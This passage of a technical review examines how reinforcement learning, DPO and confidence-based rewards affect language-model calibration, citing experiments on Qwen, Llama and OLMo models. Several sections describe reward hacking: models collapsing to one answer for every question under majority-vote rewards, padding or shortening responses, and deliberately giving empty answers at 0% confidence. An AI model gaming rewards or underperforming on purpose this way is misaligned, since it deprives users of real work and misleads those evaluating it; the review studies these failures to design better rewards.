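This objective is also linear. The paper states that, unless training also rewards variety, every optimal solution puts all the probability on one correct response, which it calls mode collapse. Its detailed proof supports a weaker claim, that the reward allows this collapse but does not require it. Any way of spreading the probability over correct responses gives $J=1$, so a model that alternates among fifty correct derivations scores as high as one that always writes the same derivation.

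A model that is always right on a question should be certain of its answer, so collapse onto a correct response isn't overconfidence either. But Ma and colleagues point out that a model's outputs change continuously with its input, while correctness can flip when one word changes. So a model that has become nearly certain on its training questions will tend to be nearly certain on similar questions that it gets wrong. The ten-question example shows a second cause of overconfidence, which applies even on the training questions if the model can't learn to tell them apart.

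### Qwen3-8B before and after

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on maths problems using GRPO with a 1-or-0 reward and no penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The trained model's average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Averaged over five sets of maths problems, calibration error on the overconfident side rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

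Whether overconfidence got worse overall is less clear. Average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. The confidence curve comes from AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the trained model's accuracy was 42.5%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so the curve implies an ECE of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.370. The curve and the ECE figures must therefore measure confidence in different ways.

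The error on the overconfident side is also larger than the total error, which is impossible under the paper's formula. The published figure probably averages only over answers in overconfident bins. If so, it could rise simply because mildly overconfident bins became accurate enough to drop out of the average.

The fall in discrimination doesn't depend on these details. AUROC for the token probabilities fell from 0.796 to 0.749, as one might expect when nearly all of them are close to 1.

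### Comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning

The idea that post-training damages calibration became widely known through OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Before post-training, confidence matched accuracy almost exactly, with an ECE of 0.007. Afterward, ECE was 0.074. Post-training combined several methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, so this comparison couldn't show which of them was responsible.

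Experiments from 2026 separate the methods, although on much smaller models. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven benchmarks, using supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. On multiple-choice tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". These are the averages over the benchmarks:

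| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The starting model had also already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence about how to fix miscalibration than about whether reinforcement learning causes it. Supervised fine-tuning fixed most of the miscalibration, and more reinforcement learning did not.

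On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. The table gives each method's accuracy, then its average confidence, for four of the middle groups.

| Group | Starting model | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34%, 0.98 | 30%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.31 |
| 5th | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.01 | 44%, 0.46 |
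| 6th | 59%, 1.00 | 67%, 0.96 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 7th | 74%, 1.00 | 79%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 |

Xie and colleagues note that after GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. The reward explains this jump. The training data included questions about whether an answer was correct, and GRPO gave a reward of 1 for the right judgment and 0 for the wrong one. As with the ten questions, certainty in the likelier option gets the highest average reward, so the best policy is always to say "Yes" when the answer is probably right and "No" when it is probably wrong. GRPO did teach the model something about its own errors, since the starting model was nearly certain even of answers that were right a third of the time. But the 1-or-0 reward trained it to give a yes or no instead of a degree of confidence. Supervised fine-tuning used the log score on the same kind of judgment, and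 the resulting confidence follows accuracy much more closely.

Such all-or-nothing confidence is awkward to use. In a further test, each model looked up documents whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%. The fine-tuned model's rate rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often it looked up documents.

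### What preference optimization leaves free

DPO uses the log score too, but applies it to preferences. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so it stays the same if training halves both.

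The loss is lowest when $\sigma(\dots)$ equals the true chance that $y_w$ is the preferred response, so DPO can give calibrated predictions of preferences. But the model's probabilities for its answers can be far more extreme than these predictions. In the ten-question example, A is preferred in six cases and B in four. If the starting model gives both the same probability and $\beta=0.05$, the value that Xie and colleagues used, the optimum requires odds of $1.5^{1/0.05}=1.5^{20}$ in favour of A, or about 3,300 to 1, which turns a 60% preference into a token probability of 99.97%.

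Real training usually stops well short of such an optimum. *CATTO* (Parikh, Panchal and colleagues, 2026) also attributes miscalibration to the fact that DPO does not constrain absolute probabilities, but the effect it measured was small. When Qwen3-4B was trained on five datasets with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the DPO stage raised ECE by 0.0002 to 0.016 on four of them and lowered it by 0.023 on the fifth. ECE was already between 0.22 and 0.28 after supervised fine-tuning, so most of the error was there before DPO.

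This seems to contradict the good results Xie and colleagues got with supervised fine-tuning. One likely reason is that the models differed in whether they reasoned before answering.

### Reasoning moves the uncertainty elsewhere

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It measures a model's confidence as the probability of the final decision token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. On the everyday-reasoning questions of CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion model began with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.168. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 0.060 and GRPO to 0.148, although GRPO gave higher accuracy (83.8% against 81.3%). On a content-moderation task, supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE from 0.173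 to 0.039, and GRPO reduced it to 0.107.

One proposed explanation is that the decision token only reflects a conclusion that the reasoning has already reached. In one of two experiments that support this, researchers sampled 64 responses to each question from the untrained models. In roughly 95% to almost 100% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the decision token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. GRPO can only make some sampled responses more likely than others, so it had almost no responses with moderate confidence to reinforce.

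In the second, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in at least 92% of cases, and still gave it a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a label, not how likely the label is to be right. Damani and colleagues offered much the same explanation for the poor ECE of token probabilities on HotpotQA.

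Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The supervised model learned to give a label straight away, while the GRPO model reasoned first, so the better calibration could come from the log score, from skipping the reasoning, or from both. Setting the three 2026 papers side by side helps, since all of them report ECE on CommonsenseQA for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

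| Experiment | Does the supervised model reason first? | ECE, supervised | ECE, GRPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues | No | 0.088 | 0.170 | not tested |
| Xie and colleagues | No | 0.014 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| Parikh and colleagues | Yes | 0.258 | not tested | 0.259 |

The training data, exact starting models and accuracies differ, so small differences between rows mean little. But the range from 0.014 to 0.258 for supervised fine-tuning is hard to explain without the effect of training on written reasoning. Parikh and colleagues used reasoning written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept only examples that ended in the right label. In these examples the label is easy to predict from the reasoning, so even the log score rewards near-certainty. The model then applies that certainty to its own reasoning, which is often wrong.

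However, reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Xie and colleagues measured label probabilities directly from the question for all their multiple-choice models, and GRPO still left a much larger calibration error than supervised fine-tuning. Both the loss and the reasoning seem to matter.

Training the decision token directly can make it more informative. Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss that pushes the token's probabilities closer to equal after a wrong answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.106, with an accuracy of 82.4%.

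### Verbalized confidence and the reward model

Verbalized confidence and token probabilities can change differently in the same training run. When Ma and colleagues asked their Qwen3-8B models to write down a confidence, overconfidence error was lower after correctness-only training with GRPO (0.363, down from 0.426), whereas for token probabilities it had risen. The stated confidences came closer to accuracy on average, mostly because accuracy rose. But their AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, barely better than chance, which made them almost useless for telling which answers were wrong. The GRPO model had never written a confidence during training, so the reward couldn't act on the number directly.

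If responses include a numerical confidence level, preference training can directly affect that number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident wording, the trained model will learn to sound confident.

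In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour confident responses. They used RewardBench, a dataset in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, then appended random scores to the responses, with 7 to 10 as high confidence and 0 to 3 as low. When the rejected response got the high score and the preferred response the low one, the reward models picked the rejected response much more often than before. The cleanest conditions compared two copies of the same response that differed only in the confidence score. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the response.

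This preference is reasonable for a good response but harder to defend for a rejected one, although people can reject a response for reasons other than factual error.

The bias also affected training. Leng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with several versions of PPO and tested its verbalized confidence on six question sets. The table gives averages across the six sets for answers produced without reasoning.

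| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| PPO, without requests for confidence | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a corrected reward calculation | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six sets in these tests, although Leng and colleagues write that it worsens calibration. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model for its confidence and the biased reward model scored the responses, ECE rose on five of the six sets relative to the supervised model, and AUROC fell almost to chance.

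Their first fix trains the reward model further, so that it scores high confidence above low confidence on a preferred response and does the opposite on a rejected one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and scores the bare response to get $\hat r$. It then compares this score with a running average $\Delta$ of earlier scores:

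$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

If a response scores one point above the average, a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below the average, the signs reverse. Neither fix requires anyone to label answers as correct, so both are easy to apply.

Both fixes lowered ECE on all six sets, but neither is a proper scoring rule for correctness. The second formula is also linear in $s$, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1 for any response it expects to score above average and 0 for any other. The first fix likewise trains the model only on whether confidence should be high or low. This may be why the models hardly improved at recognizing their own errors, as measured by AUROC, even though they became less overconfident.

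### Evidence from larger models

These controlled experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues tested the behaviour of larger models, which requires no access to token probabilities. They repeated SimpleQA with the scoring rule written into each question. Under one rule, abstaining earned 75% of the credit for a correct answer, so a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below 0.75 on average, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct, and they would have scored higher by never answering. The same happened when abstaining earned 90% of the credit.

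The models abstained more often as the credit for abstaining rose, so the rule had some effect. Kalai and colleagues interpret the low scores as strong overconfidence. But a model could also fail this test by estimating its chances correctly and then answering anyway, as it might after long training on 1-or-0 rewards.

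## Rewarding the model for being confident

Correctness-only training changes confidence as a side effect. Other methods reward confidence itself, without checking whether the answer is correct. They are attractive because they are cheaper. Correctness-only training needs someone to supply the correct answers, while a model's confidence can be measured on any question.

### Four rewards that need no answer key

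Suppose a response $y$ has $T$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary just before it writes token $t$. Three of the rewards use these distributions directly:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t),\qquad r_{\text{entropy}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t}H(p_t),\qquad r_{\text{probability}}=\prod_{t}p_t(y_t)$$

$U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. Self-certainty is therefore high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step. Entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads its probability across many tokens, so the second reward increases as entropy falls. The third reward increases with the probability of the whole response.

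Majority vote bases the reward on final answers instead. The model answers the same question several times, and each response earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced training on self-certainty in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They reasoned that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so a model rewarded for confidence might learn to write more careful reasoning until it is confident in its answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the low-entropy reward and found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy. Majority vote can serve as a reward because the most common of several answers is right more often than a single answer, so a model can learn from its own votes much as it would from a slightly unreliable answer key.

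The early results were good. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with GRPO, changing only the reward, and tested it on two sets of maths problems and one of programming tasks:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
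| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Some gains of this kind are less impressive than they look. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* notes that some of its starting models scored near zero because they didn't follow the instructions, and a model can learn to follow them without getting better at maths. But the starting model in the table could already solve most GSM8K problems, and majority vote did almost as well there as real labels.

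### The sharpening argument

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all these rewards push the model further toward the answers it was already most likely to give. They work this out in detail for majority vote.

Assume that each round of training maximizes the reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model at the start of the round. This problem has a known solution, which multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Responses with the majority answer have $r=1$, so their probability grows by a factor $\alpha=e^{1/\beta}$ before rescaling. The others have $r=0$ and a factor of 1. If the majority answer had total probability $p$, it now has

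$$p^*=\frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p+(1-p)}$$

Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $\alpha$, whether or not that answer is correct.

Take a question where the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 40%, while the right answer has 30% and a second wrong answer has the other 30%. With $\alpha=2$, the probabilities change like this:

| Full rounds | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
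|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A real update moves $p$ only a fraction $\eta$ of the way to $p^*$. With $\eta=0.1$, the first update raises the wrong answer from 40% to 41.7% instead of 57.1%, but repeated updates still lead to the same limit. He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges geometrically to 1, so the remaining doubt, $1-p$, eventually shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per update. (Their theorem gives the rate as $e^{-1/\beta}$, but the proof supports this only when every update reaches $p^*$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$, the doubt shrinks by about 5% per update as $p$ nears 1, compared with 50% for full updates.) *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had earlier stated that a majority-vote reward drives the top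 answer's probability to 1.

The proof assumes that every update makes some minimum amount of progress and that the majority answer never changes. He and colleagues checked both assumptions by training on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per vote. Each majority answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, had over 98% after 50 steps, and never changed.

But their ordinary runs used eight samples per vote, which makes the second assumption shakier. In the example above, the 40% answer would then win only about 48% of votes, if ties are broken at random. That is still nearly twice as often as either rival, so training would tend to favour it, but a few lucky votes early on could lead training to settle on the right answer instead.

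Among the other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof for those that rise with the probability the model assigns to its response, such as sequence probability. The proof doesn't cover self-certainty, because the model's next-token distributions can be sharply peaked even when the response is improbable.

Sharpening damages calibration in the same way as correctness-only training did in the ten-question example. If the model starts out calibrated on many questions like the one in the table, sharpening raises its accuracy from 34% (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) to 40%, but it raises its confidence to 100%, so calibration error goes from zero to 0.60. We should therefore expect an early gain in accuracy even as sharpening destroys the model's calibration.

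### Rise and fall

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, using majority vote as the reward. They compared it with the same model trained on true labels and tested both on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority vote matched or beat true labels. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of responses whose reward agreed with the true label both fell.

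To test whether poor settings were to blame, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question, across five rewards. The settings mostly changed when the model collapsed. With the majority-vote reward, it collapsed within 180 steps when using 32 samples per question and at about step 220 when using 16. Adding a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined everything that had helped, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

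The sharpening theorem does not predict this fall, because it assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. Under that assumption, accuracy would settle at the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually higher than that of a single response. Accuracy can fall well below this level only if some majority answers change.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority vote. On the DAPO problems, its test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, before the model collapsed. After the collapse, its responses consisted of essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. A model that gives the same answer to every question always gets the full reward, because its samples always agree. On hard problems, this is also much easier to learn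 than the maths.

Models can also exploit the other rewards. Sequence probability favours short responses, since every extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1. A response of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, gets a reward of 0.60, while one of a hundred tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, gets only 0.37. The models that He and colleagues trained on this reward gave very short responses. Rewarding low average entropy can favour longer responses. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a model can roughly halve its average entropy by doubling the length of its response with near-certain repetition. Training on low entropy, or on the average log-probability of the tokens, led to repetitive padding.

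Self-certainty and majority vote declined more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Self-certainty was especially insensitive to the settings, though it also improved the model less. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph problems, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Majority vote helped only the models with extra pretraining on maths.

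He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, which is a bit stronger than their evidence supports. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, more than 80% of rewards agreed with the true labels throughout training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model of the same size, that share was near zero by step 200.

In the second of these runs, the samples agreed completely by about step 180, so every response earned the full reward even though almost all of them were wrong. If we measure confidence by agreement between samples, the model was about 100% confident, so its calibration error was close to 1, the worst possible value.

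### One problem at a time

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. They checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. In 22 cases, training did not change whether the answer was right, but it made the model more confident in that answer. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

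The result depended on whether the most confident sampled response, which earned the highest reward, was usually correct. On the two problems where the model improved, its most likely answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward response was usually right, so training moved the model toward the right answer. On the problem where it got worse, the highest-reward response kept alternating between right and wrong.

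This fits the sharpening argument well, but that argument does not explain how majority vote could nearly match true labels on new problems. Some of the other results are even harder to explain by looking at each question separately.

### Where training stays stable

Small datasets seem to prevent the collapse. He and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the DAPO problems for 600 steps each. Models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while for those trained on 512 or more, reward rose as correctness fell. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and the runs on 512 always did.

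One likely reason is that nearly all of the 32 problems soon stop affecting the model, because a question has no further effect once all its samples agree and earn the same reward. Shafayat et al. suggest the same explanation for their own stable run on 30 problems. They add that a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still disagree, until giving every question the same answer becomes the easiest way to earn the reward. He et al. also found that the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512.

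This makes the method usable for test-time training, in which a model practises on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. He and colleagues did this with majority vote on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 maths competition:

| Model | Starting model, majority of 1,024 samples | After training, average single response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

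The model must have learned something from one question that helped with another, because training it only to always give its majority answer to each question could not have made the right-hand column higher than the left.

Calibration can change even when accuracy stays stable. In the run by Shafayat and colleagues, the trained model kept giving the same answer to nearly every test question when asked it repeatedly, whether or not that answer was correct. If the 7-billion-parameter model in the table did the same, it was almost 100% confident but right 68% of the time.

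Rewarding the majority answer can help even when that answer is wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, trained on those alone, and still saw gains on two sets of competition problems. In a smaller test, they trained on six such problems one at a time, and two other problems went from wrong to right. The smaller test is weak evidence, because those two were the same problems that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so the model's answers to them were already easy to change.

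### Why wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain these results by looking at the whole batch instead of the single question. One training step adds up the updates from, say, 256 questions and applies the sum to parameters that all questions share. They estimate that a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes therefore do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

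In tests on five models, the errors pushed in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled, while the useful parts of the updates added up. Apart from sampling noise, the majority-vote update pointed the same way as the update from true labels. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

Whether the errors cancel depends on what kind they are. Randomly flipping 30% of the true labels left the direction of the update intact. Flipping about the same share according to response length turned the update more than 90 degrees away from the one that true labels give. Self-certainty also fell somewhat short, because it favours the same kind of response on every question.

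This is good evidence about the early phase of training, but the runs lasted only about 20 steps. Even in that time, training with true labels raised accuracy more. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training and to 84.5% with true labels. Majority-vote training also showed signs of growing overconfidence. The share of samples that agreed with the majority started 9 points above the share that were correct. That gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote training and stayed at 9 to 10 with true labels.

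Wilson and colleagues expect majority vote to fail when many questions share the same error, and a model that gives one answer to everything is the extreme case. This could reconcile the two accounts. Errors may differ between questions at first and cancel out, but stop cancelling once the model drifts toward a common answer, after which each update makes the next one worse. Nobody has yet measured this through a full collapse. The successes also call for caution because most come from Qwen models, which can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

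### A clear case of Goodhart's law

Rewarding a model for confidence is a clearer example of Goodhart's law than most in this subject. Confidence was a useful guide to correctness before training, which is why people thought of rewarding it, but the reward rose while accuracy fell in the same training runs. The reward was also computed without information about whether the answer was right. Most other possible examples are open to dispute, because the reward includes some of that information or because accuracy and calibration changed for several reasons at once.

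The runs show both forms of Goodhart's law that El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish. The weak form appears in the small runs, where confidence on the training questions approaches 100% and no longer differs between right and wrong answers, but accuracy holds up. The strong form appears in the large runs, where the model stops answering the questions altogether.

The cause is also easy to identify in this case. Under a majority-vote reward, a model can earn the maximum reward by giving every question the same answer, so better optimization makes this outcome more likely. Even a plain 1-or-0 reward for correct answers rules it out, because a model that gave the same answer to every maths problem would earn almost nothing.

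## Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence together

A reward for confidence alone fails because a model can earn it without being right. The obvious repair is to keep paying for correct answers and add a term that compares the stated confidence with the outcome. Damani and colleagues did this in RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

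$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Under this scheme, a model that states higher confidence gains more if its answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. A model that states 0% confidence gets nothing either way.

### The theorem and the results

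Damani and colleagues prove two things about this reward. First, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is correct. This holds because the Brier score is strictly proper and the confidence has no effect on $z$. Second, among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be correct earns the most. An answer with success probability $p$ earns $p$ on average for correctness and loses $p(1-p)$ to the Brier term, which leaves

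$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

Since $p^2$ always rises with $p$, a better chance of success always pays.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Each response had to contain reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For a third of these, they had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and for another third they had removed both. They trained a second model on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers.

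| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Maths accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness-only training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after correctness-only training. On maths, it was 0.10 and 0.26. The base model's calibration error was higher than both, so correctness-only training also lowered it on these tests. RLCR's loss in accuracy was small, and on HotpotQA the difference of nine in 1,000 test questions could be chance.

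Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from getting the overall level of confidence right. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence has a Brier score of 0.235. Correctness-only training gave 0.37 and RLCR gave 0.21, so a model that stated the same number every time could have made most of that gain. RLCR also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones. The separate classifier did too, and was better at it on maths, but it requires training and running a second large model.

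The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the correctness-only model's responses lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B, a model from a different family. Its calibration error was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after correctness-only training, with nearly the same accuracy. Qwen3-8B improved less. Its error was 0.23 after RLCR and 0.36 after correctness-only training, and its confidence scores discriminated only weakly between correct and incorrect answers. On questions unlike the training data, all of these models also had lower calibration error after RLCR than after correctness-only training.

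Another group found a larger cost in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retrained several models on maths problems with both rewards and averaged the results over six maths sets:

| Model | Correctness-only accuracy | ECE | RLCR accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 0.40 | 54.8% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 0.32 | 66.0% | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 0.35 | 52.1% | 0.29 |

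Two of the six sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so differences of a point or two mean little. A seven-point loss on the Llama model is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, since training may not reach the best policy.

### When failure pays

The $p^2$ result depends on the Brier term's weight, $k$. A model with honest confidence receives an average reward of $p-kp(1-p)$. With the Brier term alone, the average reward is $-p(1-p)$. The table adds a fourth reward, which uses the log score in place of the Brier score.

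| Chance of success | Brier term alone | Correctness, Brier weight 1 | Correctness, Brier weight 2 | Correctness, log weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the Brier term alone, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores the same as a correct answer given with 100% confidence, and it is much easier to produce. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and continued training it with this reward. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

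Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The model answers wrongly or not at all, and states low confidence, because doing so gets more reward than trying. A model can always lower its chance of success, even though it can't raise it at will. For example, a model that could answer a question correctly 40% of the time could make a real attempt only half the time, write gibberish otherwise, and accurately state a 20% chance of success.

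With weight 2, the expected reward is $p(2p-1)$, which falls until $p$ reaches one quarter and then rises, but stays below zero until $p$ reaches one half. A model with a 40% chance of success would therefore earn a little more by improving slightly, but more still by giving up, since honest effort gets −0.08 and certain failure gets 0. With the log score at weight 1, giving up is better for any chance of success below about 65%.

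### A test at zero confidence

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe from this. They allow any pair of smooth functions, $f(c)$ for a correct answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, so the bonus for being right can itself depend on the stated confidence. The expected reward is $p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c)$. For honest confidence to be optimal, its derivative must be zero at $c=p$, which forces the two slopes into a fixed ratio:

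$$f'(c)=(1-c)\,s(c),\qquad g'(c)=-c\,s(c)$$

The derivative of the expected reward is then $(p-c)\,s(c)$. If $s$ is never negative, the expected reward doesn't fall as $c$ rises toward $p$ and doesn't rise as $c$ moves past $p$, so the honest report, $c = p$, maximizes it.

The remaining question is whether a better chance of success pays. Let $M(p)$ be the expected reward with honest confidence. The slope condition makes most of its derivative cancel, and what remains is

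$$M'(p)=f(p)-g(p)$$

A higher chance of success never lowers the expected reward as long as a correct answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one at every level of confidence. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises, the gap between them is smallest at zero confidence, so it is enough to check that $f(0)\ge g(0)$. Tan and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If $s$ is always positive, reporting confidence honestly is the only way to maximize the expected reward, and a higher chance of success always increases it.

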